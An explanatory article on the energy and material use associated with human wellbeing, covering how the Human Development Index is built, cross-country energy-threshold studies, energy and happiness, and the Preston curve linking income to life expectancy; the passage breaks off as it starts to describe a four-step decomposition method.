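# How much energy and material human wellbeing requires

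## What is being measured, and in what units

People use energy as food, as fuel for cooking and heating, as electricity, and indirectly through the goods, roads and buildings that other people make with it. Researchers usually measure a year's use in gigajoules (GJ). A gigajoule is a billion joules, roughly the energy in 30 litres of petrol. Late-Palaeolithic foragers used about 5 GJ per person a year, including food, according to *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020). The world average is now about 80 GJ. People in the poorest countries each use only a few gigajoules of commercial fuel and electricity. Nana Bianca's *The Top Countries by Energy Consumption Per Capita in 2024*, which draws on the Energy Institute's industry statistics, lists Kuwait at 383 GJ per person, Qatar at 769 and Iceland at 788.

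Kuwait uses nearly five times as much energy per person as the world average, and its life expectancy was 80.4 years in 2023. The United Nations Development Programme's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025) gives Costa Rica a slightly higher life expectancy, 80.8 years, on an average income of $23,417, well under half of Kuwait's $56,612.

Environmental researchers ask this question because they want to know how far rich societies could cut their energy use without making lives worse, at a time when billions of other people still lack basic goods. Philosophers who write about digital minds (minds that would run on computer hardware) ask it because they need a figure for humans to compare how much wellbeing humans and machines could get from the same energy, if such minds can have welfare at all.

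### Outcomes and theories of welfare

How much energy and material wellbeing requires depends on how wellbeing is measured. Researchers have compared three kinds of measures with energy use or other environmental pressures. Objective indicators are facts that an outsider can check, such as life expectancy, child mortality or years of schooling. Composite indices combine several indicators into one number. Self-reports are people's own ratings of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10 (life satisfaction), or their records of how they feel at moments sampled during the day (experienced wellbeing).

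Which family deserves the most weight depends on what wellbeing is. Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three groups, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry does. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people for reasons beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

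A hedonist should care most about experienced wellbeing. A desire theorist has reason to look at choices. Economists adopted desire theory largely because anyone can observe what people buy, while pleasures are private and hard to compare. On this view, someone who keeps working for a higher income and spends it is presumably getting something they want, even if their reported mood hasn't changed in years. For an objective list theorist, life expectancy and schooling are close to direct evidence of wellbeing. Much of the environmental research takes this last approach, starting from human needs. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues describe an argument common in the field, that basic needs are finite, universal and can be fully satisfied, while the means of satisfying them vary with culture and technology.

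Each theory has awkward cases, and some of them bear on consumption. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its user any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, while they lie still. The user would get the highest possible score on a scale of momentary feeling, but many people think the user's life would be a bad one. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that brings no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning, which the user can always satisfy for free. If more satisfied desires always meant a better life, taking up the drug would improve the user's life. Some consumption may likewise only satisfy wants that earlier consumption created. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to stay because he has no idea what life as a cook or gardener would be like. People who report high satisfaction while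 consuming very little might be in his position, or they might be doing well.

Adaptation makes self-reports even harder to interpret. If people get used to their circumstances, their answers will stop improving as they grow richer, and will hide injustice when those circumstances are bad. Social scientists favour life satisfaction as a measure, but philosophers disagree about where it fits among theories of wellbeing. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* criticises the threefold scheme for leaving out views on which wellbeing is a relation between a person and their own life, such as satisfaction or endorsement. Other philosophers treat life satisfaction as a kind of desire theory, in which the relevant desires are about one's life as a whole.

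### The Human Development Index

The composite index that researchers use most is the Human Development Index (HDI), which UNDP calculates in two steps. In the first step it turns each indicator into a number between 0 and 1:

index = (actual value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give the minimum and maximum values. Life expectancy at birth runs from 20 to 85 years. Expected years of schooling (what a child starting school can look forward to) run from 0 to 18, and mean years of schooling (what adults of 25 and over have had) from 0 to 15. UNDP averages the two schooling indices into one. Gross national income per person runs from $100 to $75,000, in 2021 dollars adjusted for differences in prices between countries, and here UNDP takes natural logarithms:

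income index = (ln income − ln 100) ÷ (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

In the second step it takes the geometric mean:

HDI = (health index × education index × income index)^(1/3)

For Benin in 2023, a life expectancy of 60.8 years gives a health index of 0.628. Expected schooling of 10.4 years and mean schooling of 3.2 years give an education index of 0.396, and an income of $3,806 gives an income index of 0.550. The cube root of the product of the three indices is Benin's Human Development Index, 0.515.

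UNDP uses the logarithm of income because an extra dollar does less to expand what people can do and be the more dollars they already have. With these limits, every doubling of income adds about 0.105 to the income index, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $30,000 to $60,000. Income above $75,000 adds nothing, and nine countries exceeded that level in 2023, including Norway, Qatar and Singapore. Expected schooling is also capped, at 18 years. Türkiye's figure is 19.8 years, but its published HDI of 0.853 can be reproduced only by entering 18.

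The curve of the HDI against income flattens partly because of how UNDP counts income. The same is true of a plot against energy, to the extent that energy use rises with income. UNDP's method has changed over time. In the *Human Development Report 1994* (1994), UNDP applied the discount to income above the world average, then $5,120, and set the maximum at $40,000. The current limits seem to still apply in the newest edition, since India's figures for 2025, as given in *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) by the Indian education site Jagran Josh, yield 0.699 under the formula above, close to the published 0.700.

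Another problem is that the HDI includes income. Costa Rica is ahead of Kuwait on life expectancy and both measures of schooling, but Kuwait has the higher HDI (0.852 against 0.833) entirely because of its higher income. Richer countries tend to use more energy, so the HDI, unlike life expectancy alone, will tend to rise with energy use even among countries whose people are no healthier or better educated.

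The flattening across countries is also distinct from a slowdown over time. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) puts the rise in the global HDI at just 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. UNDP projects a shortfall about 2.5 times larger in the least developed countries than in the rich countries of the OECD, so the slowdown is not due to the world reaching the top of the scale.

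### Energy and material

Primary energy is energy as it comes out of nature, such as coal at the mine or crude oil at the well. Final energy is what reaches the user, such as electricity at the socket or fuel in the tank. A coal plant that converts 40% of its heat into electricity burns 2.5 GJ of primary energy for every gigajoule it sends out. A wind turbine burns no fuel, so statisticians count a gigajoule of wind power by convention, either as one gigajoule of primary energy or as the 2.5 GJ of coal it replaces. Under the first convention, a country that switched from coal to wind power would record less than half as much primary energy for the same amount of electricity.

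Millward-Hopkins and colleagues call such assumptions arbitrary, and they work in final energy partly for that reason. Final energy is also a step closer to what people want, but it is still used to provide services such as heating and mobility, which in turn provide comfort and company. A draughty flat needs far more final energy than a well-insulated one to be equally warm. A national average also doesn't show how energy is distributed. A country can use more than enough energy for everyone to live decently while many of its people still do not.

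Most national figures are territorial. IndexMundi's *Energy use (kg of oil equivalent per capita)*, citing the International Energy Agency, defines a country's use as production plus imports, adjusted for changes in stocks, minus exports and fuel for ships and aircraft on international routes. Small differences in definition can greatly change a country's ranking. Singapore comes third in the 2024 list, at 649 GJ, but is not among the top seven in IndexMundi's older one, probably because the Energy Institute counts the fuel that foreign ships take on in Singapore's port as part of the country's use.

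Territorial accounts also leave out the energy that factories abroad use to make a country's imports. Consumption-based accounts add this energy and subtract the energy used to make exports, so the energy used to make the steel in a Norwegian's Korean car counts towards Norway's total. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues report from earlier work that the energy use of countries with good social outcomes looks higher on a consumption basis, because those countries have moved energy-intensive industry elsewhere. When an economy seems to have grown without using more energy, this is usually a result of the accounting method.

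A country's material footprint is a consumption-based measure of raw material use. It is the total weight of crops, timber, fossil fuels, ores and minerals extracted anywhere in the world to meet that country's demand. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex PHDI Table* (2025) gives Norway 37.5 tonnes per person in 2023, Iceland 32.2 and Germany 24.3. Jagran Josh puts the world average at 12.8 tonnes and India's figure at 5.4. The footprint is a rough guide to the scale of material use, but a poor guide to scarcity or damage because it counts a tonne of gravel the same as a tonne of copper ore.

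A gigajoule a year is hard to picture next to a light bulb, a human body or a computer, all of which have ratings in watts. A watt is one joule per second and a year has about 31.5 million seconds, so 1 GJ a year is a steady flow of about 32 watts. That allows some useful comparisons:

- A diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day is about 97 watts.
- The 15.3 GJ of final energy a year that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimate for a decent life in 2050 is about 485 watts, or five such diets.
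- An annual 75 GJ, slightly below today's world average for primary energy, is about 2.4 kilowatts.
- Iceland's 788 GJ is about 25 kilowatts.

The 485 watts are final energy and the 2.4 kilowatts are primary energy, so the true gap between them is smaller than it looks. Our World in Data's *Primary energy consumption per capita* (2026) uses kilowatt-hours (278 per gigajoule). IndexMundi uses kilograms of oil equivalent (about 0.042 GJ each), and its 2014 figure for Kuwait converts to 384 GJ, almost exactly the 2024 value.

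### What a flat curve can mean

When a measure of wellbeing climbs quickly with energy use and then seems to level off, people tend to confuse four different ideas. Diminishing returns means that each further unit of energy adds less than the one before, though the total may rise without limit. Saturation means that the measured outcome stops rising, or nearly stops. Satiation means that a person has enough of something and would gain nothing from more. A ceiling effect comes from the upper limit of the scale, so someone who answers 10 out of 10 this year cannot answer 11 next year, however much their life has improved.

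A measure of wellbeing can level off even when people still want more of what it measures. Life expectancy, for example, could stop rising with energy use although almost everyone wants to live longer. People can also have enough of one good and want more of another, such as when they have all the bread they want but would like a bigger house. The HDI has diminishing returns to income because UNDP takes the logarithm of income, and a ceiling effect because UNDP doesn't count income per person above $75,000. Neither feature is evidence that people have all the income they want.

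The invented numbers below illustrate the difference. The logarithmic curve starts at 3 points and gains one point with every doubling of energy use. The curve with an upper limit follows the formula 9x ÷ (x + 10), where x is energy use, so it approaches 9 but never reaches it. The unlimited quantity gains one point for every additional 10 GJ, and the last column shows what a survey would record for it on a scale that stops at 10.

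| Energy (GJ a year) | Logarithmic curve | Curve with an upper limit | Unlimited quantity | Same quantity on a scale capped at 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 40 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 80 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| 160 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 18.5 | 10.0 |
| 320 | 9.0 | 8.7 | 34.5 | 10.0 |
| 640 | 10.0 | 8.9 | 66.5 | 10.0 |

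On a graph with a linear axis, the range up to 80 GJ takes up only the first eighth of the width. By that point the logarithmic curve has risen four of its seven points, the curve with a limit five of its six, and the capped record all seven. All three therefore seem to rise steeply at the left edge and then stay more or less flat, and the scatter in data from real countries would make them easy to confuse.

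The benefit of more energy differs greatly among the three cases. On the logarithmic curve, going from 320 to 640 GJ produces the same gain as going from 5 to 10, though it takes 64 times as much additional energy. On the curve with a limit, the same increase from 320 to 640 GJ adds about a tenth of a point. In the third case, the unlimited quantity rises by 32 points, but the survey detects none of that gain.

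Plotting wellbeing against the logarithm of energy gives every doubling of energy the same width, so a logarithmic curve becomes a straight line, while a curve with a real limit still flattens. A curve also flattens when the measurement scale has a maximum score, even if wellbeing itself keeps rising. Changing the axis can't recover differences the scale never recorded, so distinguishing a real limit from a ceiling effect requires evidence about the scale itself.

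## Comparing countries by energy use and human development

Researchers have plotted countries' development against their energy use since at least the 1970s. The plots nearly always show development rising steeply with energy use at first, then levelling off. The amount of energy use at which it levels off is much less clear. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues found that earlier estimates of the primary energy use associated with an HDI above 0.8 ranged from 30 GJ to more than 100 GJ per person.

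### Studies from 2000 to 2016

Pasternak (2000), in *Global Energy Futures and Human Development*, used electricity rather than total energy. He plotted 1997 HDI against electricity use per person for the 60 most populous countries with an HDI, home to about 90% of the world's people. No country below 4,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) had an HDI of 0.9 or more, and every country above 5,000 kWh did. Pasternak therefore put the threshold at 4,000 kWh (14.4 GJ), about a third of what Americans were using. Countries with high electricity use consumed roughly 7.5 units of total primary energy for every unit of electricity, so a country at the threshold would use about 108 GJ of primary energy per person.

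Pasternak found this threshold by looking at the plot. The curve he fitted to the same points has no flat part:

HDI = 0.091 × ln(kWh per person) + 0.0724

Every doubling of electricity use adds 0.063 to the HDI on this curve, however much a country already uses. The curve gives an HDI of 0.83 at 4,000 kWh and reaches 0.9 at about 8,900 kWh. It still accounts for 84% of the variation between countries, compared with 81% for a similar curve based on primary energy. So the bend that Pasternak saw may just reflect steadily diminishing returns.

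The HDI includes income, which could itself produce the correlation. Pasten and Santamarina (2012) see this bias in several such indices. To check for it, Pasternak removed income from the HDI and found the same threshold. Electricity use then predicted the remaining index, which combined life expectancy and education, slightly better than income did.

The energy scientist Vaclav Smil compared primary energy with food supply, female mortality, education and infant survival in his 2003 book *Energy at the Crossroads*. A reader commenting at Low-tech Magazine (2018) recalled that Smil found little or no improvement in these measures above roughly 70 to 110 GJ per person.

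*Understanding the role of energy consumption in human development* (Martínez and Ebenhack, 2008) plots human development against energy use for 120 nations. Human development rises steeply with energy use among the poorest countries, moderately among countries in transition, and essentially not at all among heavy users. Large energy exporters, such as the OPEC countries and some former Soviet states, follow a separate curve. This is probably partly because extracting and processing oil and gas takes a lot of energy, which counts as the exporter's own use.

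Steinberger and Roberts (2009), in *Across a Moving Threshold*, fitted an explicit formula to data from 74 countries:

HDI = 1 − e^A × E^B

Here E is primary energy per person in gigajoules. Steinberger and Roberts estimated A and B separately for every fifth year from 1975 to 2005, weighting countries by population. For 2005 they got A = 1.24 and B = −0.72, which means that each doubling of energy use closes about 39% of the remaining gap between a country's HDI and 1, and that the curve reaches an HDI of 0.8 at about 50 GJ. They preferred this formula to a logarithm because a logarithmic curve eventually rises above 1, the maximum possible HDI. But this choice builds the upper limit into the curve, so its good fit is not evidence that development itself has a limit.

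Steinberger and Roberts used territorial figures. *The energy requirements of a developed world* (Arto Olaizola, Capellán Pérez and colleagues, 2016) used consumption-based figures, or energy footprints, for 40 countries from 1995 to 2008. The smallest footprint associated with high development was 33% above the world's average energy use, or about 100 to 106 GJ if that average was 75 to 80 GJ. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues cite the study as finding that social gains stop somewhere between 100 and 150 GJ.

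### The best performers at each level of energy use

*Human well-being and per capita energy use* (Jackson et al., 2022) examines how well the best-performing countries do at each level of energy use, rather than how well a typical country does. It uses energy data for 140 countries from 1971 to 2018 and nine measures of health, economic and environmental conditions, including life expectancy, infant mortality, happiness, food supply, air quality, and access to electricity and basic sanitation.

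For each measure, Jackson's team traced the upper edge of the cloud of points. The edge shows the best result that countries achieved with a given amount of energy, and the threshold is where it stops rising much. For a country below the edge, the vertical distance to it shows how much better the best countries do with the same energy, and the horizontal distance shows how much more energy the country uses than the best countries need for the same result. Stanford News' *Stanford study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health* describes the analysis as separating the energy that improves wellbeing from energy that countries waste or use for other purposes, such as trade. The method can't make that separation, because a country might also use more energy if its winters are cold or its towns are far apart.

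Eight of the nine measures levelled off between 10 and 75 GJ per person, five of them between 10 and 30 GJ. According to Schlesinger's *The Pursuit of Happiness*, access to electricity and sanitation levelled off at 12 to 15 GJ, while food supply rose in a nearly straight line until about 70 GJ. Air quality was the exception, and kept improving up to 125 GJ. Jackson suggests that countries tend to develop on dirty fuels and clean up their air only once they are rich and their people demand it, which would mean that the extra energy use does not itself clean the air.

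The world average in 2018 was 79 GJ per person, and the United States used 284 GJ per person. Jackson and colleagues conclude that if everyone had an equal share of the world's energy, and nothing other than energy were holding countries back, all countries could in principle reach at least 95% of the best performance on every measure. This can be true even of air quality, which has a higher threshold, because a country can get within 5% of the maximum well before the curve goes flat.

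Thresholds are lower when they are based on the best-performing countries, which form the edge of the data, than when they are based on the average. If one country reaches a life expectancy of 80 on 40 GJ per person, the edge reaches 80 there, even if most countries with the same energy use only reach 70. The edge also depends on few countries, so a favourable climate, an unusually good health service or bad statistics in one of them can move it. Where many countries have similar energy use, one of them is more likely to do exceptionally well by chance. Because far more countries use 40 GJ per person than 400 GJ, the edge could level off while the average is still rising.

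The ten countries that performed best for their energy use included Sri Lanka, Cuba and Bangladesh, but also Norway and Iceland. Iceland uses more energy per person than almost any other country, so a high rank must reflect results close to the best possible rather than low energy use.

| Study | Countries and years | Energy measure | What the threshold describes | Threshold per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
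| Pasternak | 60 in 1997 | Electricity | Lowest use with an HDI of 0.9 | 4,000 kWh (about 108 GJ primary) |
| Steinberger and Roberts | 74 from 1975 to 2005 | Primary, within borders | Average curve at an HDI of 0.8 | 110 GJ in 1975, 50 GJ in 2005 |
| Arto Olaizola and colleagues | 40 from 1995 to 2008 | Primary, including trade | Smallest footprint with high development | 33% above world average use |
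| Jackson and colleagues | 140 from 1971 to 2018 | Primary, within borders | Plateau of the best performers | 10 to 75 GJ for eight of nine measures |

### Why the thresholds differ

The choice of HDI cut-off alone can produce most of the range. The figures below come from putting different HDI values into Steinberger and Roberts's formula and rounding to the nearest 10 GJ.

| HDI | Energy on the 1975 curve (GJ) | Energy on the 2005 curve (GJ) |
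|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.70 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.80 | 110 | 50 |
| 0.85 | 210 | 80 |
| 0.90 | 480 | 140 |

In 2005, an HDI of 0.9 went with nearly three times as much energy as an HDI of 0.8. Someone who thinks 0.8 is good enough will conclude that the world already uses plenty of energy, and someone who insists on 0.9 will conclude that it uses far too little, though both are reading the same curve. (The 480 GJ for 1975 is more than nearly any country used, so it mainly shows how flat the curve was by then.)

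The meaning of an HDI of 0.8 has also changed over time. Steinberger and Roberts's data come from an older version of the index, which took a simple average of its three parts, used adult literacy instead of mean years of schooling, and ignored income above $40,000.

Studies that leave out income tend to find lower thresholds. According to Vogel et al., Steinberger and Roberts's later work found a threshold of 25 to 40 GJ of primary energy for life expectancy and literacy. They also report that a 2015 study by Lamb and Rao found 22 to 58 GJ of final energy for life expectancy and access to basic needs, a range that would be higher if measured in primary energy. Counting traded goods, as Arto Olaizola and colleagues did, also raises the threshold.

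### The falling energy cost of a given HDI

The table also shows that the energy use associated with an HDI of 0.8 fell by more than half between 1975 and 2005. The world's average energy use was 60% of this threshold in 1975, equal to it by about 1990, and 150% of it by 2005. From around 1990, the world used enough energy to give everyone an HDI of 0.8, if it had shared the energy equally and every country had turned it into development as well as the average country did.

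In Pasternak's data, the best HDI values rose from about 0.875 in 1980 to 0.925 in 1997, but countries reached the plateau at around 4,000 kWh in both years. According to the caption of *Figure 6.36* in a report by the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, improved efficiency further reduced the energy needed for a given HDI between 2012 and 2017.

Better technology may explain part of this trend. Modern lamps, fridges and power stations do the same job with less energy, and more people have access to them than in 1975. But Steinberger and Roberts found the same trend in life expectancy and education when they left income out, and they suggest that some of the progress had little to do with energy efficiency. In Senegal, for example, energy use was the same in 2018 as in 1971, at 12 GJ per person, while life expectancy rose by 20 years, according to EnterpriseAM.

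Trade could make the fall look bigger than it was, because rich countries have moved industry abroad, as Akizu-Gardoki, Bueno and colleagues point out in *Decoupling between human development and energy consumption within footprint accounts*. But this probably doesn't explain most of the fall. The energy that left rich countries' accounts was added to those of China and other exporters, and China counts heavily in a curve weighted by population.

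Because the threshold falls over time, no figure in this literature is a fixed human requirement. The 50 GJ threshold for 2005 reflects the technology, medicine and institutions that countries had that year.

### Energy use and happiness

The HDI leaves out how people feel about their lives. Okulicz-Kozaryn and Altman (2019), in *The Happiness-Energy Paradox*, combined four decades of data from several sources and found no relationship between life satisfaction and energy use across nations, states or counties.

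For rich places, this agrees with Jackson and colleagues' finding that happiness levels off at high energy use. The two studies are harder to reconcile for poor countries, where Jackson and colleagues found that happiness rises steeply with energy use. This could be because they traced only the happiest countries at each level of energy use, and the average country need not follow the same pattern. The results could also differ because the two teams chose different countries or handled income differently.

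The lack of a relationship between energy use and wellbeing across counties is weak evidence about what energy does for people. A county with an oil refinery uses an enormous amount of energy, but its residents don't get much of it. People in a county with harsh winters need more heating to be as comfortable as people in a mild one. Okulicz-Kozaryn and Altman leave the cause of their result open.

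### What a plateau across countries can't show

A country can be on the flat part of the curve while some of its people could still benefit from more energy. Suppose a country averages 150 GJ per person, twice the upper end of Jackson's range, but nine in ten people use 165 GJ and the rest use 15 GJ. The poorest tenth might gain a great deal from more heating or a fridge. If benefits rise with the logarithm of energy use, an extra gigajoule is worth 11 times as much to someone in that tenth as to anyone else in the country.

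Much of a country's energy also never reaches its households. Visualizing Energy's *Does more energy use increase the level of human development?* compares Denmark and Iceland, which have about the same HDI, although Denmark uses 122 GJ per person and Iceland 672. Aluminium smelters use a lot of Iceland's energy, and Iceland exports most of the metal. If the smelters closed, Icelanders would lose jobs and export income, but they could heat their homes as well as they do now.

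Footprint accounts can reassign the energy used to make exported aluminium to the people who buy it, but they can't do the same for knowledge or security. Some of Senegal's 20 extra years of life probably came from vaccines and drugs that researchers in high-energy countries developed. A country under an ally's military protection is safer without using the energy that the ally's forces use. If every country had used 12 GJ per person since 1971, Senegal might have done much worse. This argument is weaker because laboratories and armies use a small share of a rich country's energy, so maintaining them would require far less than 284 GJ per person. It is stronger if only a large, high-energy economy can pay for them.

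Cutting energy use to 75 GJ is also different from having lived on that amount for decades, with towns, houses and transport built to suit it. Americans who had to live on 75 GJ next year would still have their present suburbs and long drives to work. Pasternak warned that his threshold did not mean countries above it were wasteful, since incomes kept rising with electricity use and could pay for a higher standard of living. Chenghao Wang, one of Jackson's co-authors, was similarly cautious, saying that using still more energy "might only marginally improve human well-being" in most countries well above the world average. His claim does not show that those countries could use much less without loss.

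There is some evidence that a country can reduce its energy use per person without lowering its HDI. US energy use per person has fallen slightly since the late 1970s, while the country's HDI has risen. Stanford News attributes the fall mostly to better efficiency. But a slight fall over four decades is weak evidence of what would happen if energy use were cut by three-quarters.

Comparisons between countries may also overstate how much energy people need. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues point out that such studies are based on existing societies, with their inequality, dependence on cars and consumption that meets no need. If even the best-performing countries waste energy, the requirement could be lower than any threshold on the curve.

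### Energy and prosperity

Income shows much less sign of levelling off as energy use rises. *Scaling the human niche* (Hamilton, 2025) plots the energy use and GDP of countries from 1960 to 2021 and finds that the two rise together. In 2014, energy use per person ranged from 200 watts (about 6 GJ a year) in South Sudan to 26,000 watts (about 820 GJ a year) in Qatar, and GDP per person varied nearly 500-fold across countries.

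This is compatible with a plateau in health. Steinberger (2020) found that recent gains in life expectancy were only weakly linked to growth in primary energy use, while GDP growth was closely linked to it. The dispute is therefore largely about what counts as doing well. People who think high incomes matter only for survival and schooling can accept a threshold, but those who also value what those incomes buy have no reason to stop at 75 GJ, at least until economies can grow without using more energy.

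EPRINC's *Vast Majority of World Will Need More Energy* (2022) argues from group averages. Countries with a "very high" HDI use 2.3 times as much energy per person as those with a "high" HDI and nine times as much as those with a "low" one. But the average for the top group doesn't show how much energy a country needs to join it, because the group includes both Denmark and countries that use several times as much per person, such as Iceland and the Gulf states.

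The case for more energy is much stronger in poor countries. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University argues that a country can meet current targets for universal electrification while its hospitals run on diesel generators and its factories work below capacity. It cites a proposed minimum of 1,000 kWh of electricity per person a year, with 300 for homes and 700 for industry and commerce. That is a quarter of Pasternak's threshold. Jackson and colleagues also want energy use to rise in countries well below the world average.

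Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly addresses new questions instead of repeating Jackson's analysis. *SDG Charter 2025* (2025), from the Indian research institute TERI, supports the usual view that the correlation between the HDI and energy use has weakened among developed countries and stayed high among developing ones. *Societal well-being and resource use* (2025) challenges part of that view by arguing for an S-shaped curve, on which wellbeing rises slowly at very low resource use, then quickly, then slowly again. The difference matters most for the poorest countries, where Martínez and Ebenhack thought small amounts of extra energy could bring tremendous gains. On an S-shaped curve, the first increases bring little gain until a country reaches the steeper part of the curve. As *Behind the Paper* explains, the evidence for the S-shape comes from material footprints, so it may not apply to energy.

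In the preprint *Multiple satisfier pathways to human well-being and their environmental footprints*, Berthet, Banke and colleagues (2026) group 173 countries by how their social outcomes, material living standards and environmental footprints changed between 2000 and 2020, instead of fitting a single curve. They find several distinct paths. If countries do follow different paths, a curve fitted to all of them in one year poorly predicts what any one country would gain by using more energy or lose by using less.

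## Income and life expectancy across countries and within them

A curve fitted to one year's data is also a poor guide to the future if the curve shifts over time, as Steinberger and Roberts found for energy. In 1975, the demographer Samuel Preston had shown the same shift for income in *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development*. He plotted countries' life expectancy against income per person around 1900, 1930 and 1960. In each period, life expectancy rose steeply with income among poor countries and slowly among rich ones. But each curve lay above the one before, so people in the 1960s lived longer than people in equally rich countries had in the 1930s. Researchers now call this plot the Preston curve.

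Preston estimated how much life expectancy would have risen if countries had grown richer but stayed on the 1930s curve. He attributed that part of the gain, 10 to 25% of the world's total between the 1930s and the 1960s, to income growth, and the remaining 75 to 90% to the upward shift of the curve. He explained the shift by medical progress, and *Impact of Economic Conditions and Crises on Mortality and its Predictability* lists vaccines and antibiotics among the causes he had in mind.

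Later data show the same two movements. *Wealthier is Healthier* (Pritchett and Summers, 1996) sorts countries into four groups by income, once for 1960 and again for 1990, with incomes in 1985 dollars adjusted for differences in prices.

| Group of countries | Income in 1960 | Life expectancy in 1960 | Income in 1990 | Life expectancy in 1990 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Poorest quarter | $540 | 41 | $660 | 50 |
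| Second quarter | $1,069 | 43 | $1,727 | 61 |
| Third quarter | $1,803 | 60 | $3,795 | 69 |
| Richest quarter | $5,172 | 67 | $11,422 | 76 |

The third income quarter in 1990 was poorer than the richest quarter in 1960, but its people lived two years longer. The poorest quarter in 1990 outlived the second quarter in 1960 by seven years on about 60% of the income. At incomes of around $1,800, however, life expectancy rose by only about a year, perhaps because the groups contained different countries in 1960 and 1990.

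### How much of the flattening is due to the axis

In the 1990 figures, the curve of life expectancy against income flattens sharply on a linear income axis and much less on a logarithmic one. The table below gives the slope between neighbouring groups, first per extra $1,000 of income and then per doubling of income.

| Step in 1990 | Years of life per extra $1,000 | Years of life per doubling |
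|---|---:|---:|
| Poorest to second quarter | 10.3 | 7.9 |
| Second to third quarter | 3.9 | 7.0 |
| Third to richest quarter | 0.9 | 4.4 |

An extra $1,000 of income went with a gain in life expectancy 11 times as large at the bottom of the income range as at the top, but for a doubling of income the gain was less than twice as large. Most of the apparent plateau therefore reflects a logarithmic relationship, in which each doubling of income adds the same number of years. Some flattening remains among rich countries even when income is compared by doublings.

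Researchers have fitted curves of both kinds. *Global Disparities in Premature Mortality* relates early death to the logarithm of income in 169 countries, with a separate level for each year from 1950 to 2019. This turns the shift into a calendar: a country whose death rates match an older curve is so many years behind what its income would predict. *Global divergence in critical income for adult and childhood survival* instead uses the Michaelis–Menten formula from biochemistry:

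survival = maximum × income ÷ (income + critical income)

Here the critical income is the income at which survival reaches half its maximum. This formula has a built-in upper limit, as does Steinberger and Roberts's formula for energy.

Preston used a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. The 1960 figures also have that shape. A doubling of income was associated with about 2 more years of life expectancy between the two poorest groups, 23 between the middle two and 5 between the two richest. Four group averages are weak evidence, but they suggest that very poor countries may once have needed more than a small rise in income before life expectancy increased much.

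### Income, knowledge or schooling

Preston treated his curve as an association, but Pritchett and Summers argued that higher income improves health. Two objections to this are that healthy people earn more, and that something else, such as good government, might make a country both rich and healthy.

To control for lasting differences between countries, Pritchett and Summers compared changes over five-year periods between 1960 and 1985 in 58 developing countries. Where income rose by 1% more, infant mortality fell by about 0.2% more, with schooling held constant. The estimate was 0.7% when they compared levels of income and infant mortality across countries and left schooling out, which suggests that the raw Preston curve greatly overstates the effect of income.

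They then looked for instruments, meaning things that change a country's income without affecting infants in any other way. One was the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. If the world price of copper rises, a copper exporter gets richer for reasons unrelated to its clinics. They also tried the investment rate, the black-market premium on foreign currency and distortions in the exchange rate. Each of the four gave a larger effect than the simple estimate, and using all four together gave 0.28%.

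This is decent evidence of causation, but weaker than the agreement suggests. The terms of trade are the most convincing instrument, but their estimate of 0.98% was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The investment rate gave a precise 0.35%, but a well-run country might both invest more and vaccinate more children. Pritchett and Summers themselves rejected the black-market premium because it soars during unrest, which also harms children directly. A trial that gives money to some families at random can avoid these problems, and at least one has counted infant deaths.

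An effect of this size is also compatible with a flattening curve. If doubling income cuts infant mortality by a fifth, it prevents 20 deaths per thousand births where the rate is 100, but only 2 where the rate is 10.

Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney (2006) agree that health is strongly correlated with income outside the rich countries, but they attribute the long rise in life expectancy mainly to knowledge, science and technology, including public health. This fits the upward shift better than income does, since poor countries can adopt a vaccine or chlorinate water without first becoming rich. It also helps explain why life expectancy differs so much between countries with similar incomes. In 1990, for example, it was 66 years in Brazil and 75 in Costa Rica. *Why do some countries do better or worse in life expectancy* finds that Brazil and Ethiopia were above the curve in every year from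 2014 to 2018, while the United States was below it throughout.

A third camp stresses education. Lutz and Kebede (2018), in *Education and Health*, redrew the Preston curve with adults' average years of schooling in place of income. The relation became nearly straight, and the upward shift largely disappeared. They concluded that schooling drives much of what people had credited to income and medicine. Preston had found something similar in a follow-up study that added literacy and food supply. In both 1940 and 1970, ten percentage points more literacy went with about two more years of life expectancy.

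Schooling plausibly saves lives, since a literate mother can more easily follow a doctor's instructions or learn how infections spread. But the disappearance of the shift when life expectancy is plotted against schooling is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Schooling rose almost everywhere while vaccines and antibiotics were spreading, so some of its apparent effect could be theirs. How much accounting for schooling reduces the estimated effect of income also depends heavily on the kind of comparison. In Pritchett and Summers's comparison of changes, the estimate fell only from 0.24% to 0.19%, while in their comparison of levels it fell from 0.71% to 0.42%.

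Part of the dispute is also about whether to credit income or the things it pays for. If a country gets richer and builds sewers, Pritchett and Summers count the lives saved as an effect of income. They deliberately left sanitation, food and doctors out of their equations because higher incomes pay for them. Someone who thinks public health matters most would credit the sewers. Both views can be right about that country, but they lead to different advice for a poor country that could build sewers now.

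### Splitting the gains between energy, carbon and income

Steinberger, Lamb and Sakai (2020), in *Your money or your life?*, adapted Preston's approach to energy and carbon emissions. They used 70 countries with 80% of the world's people, whose life expectancy rose by almost 14 years between 1971 and 2014. Their method, which they call functional dynamic decomposition, has four steps:

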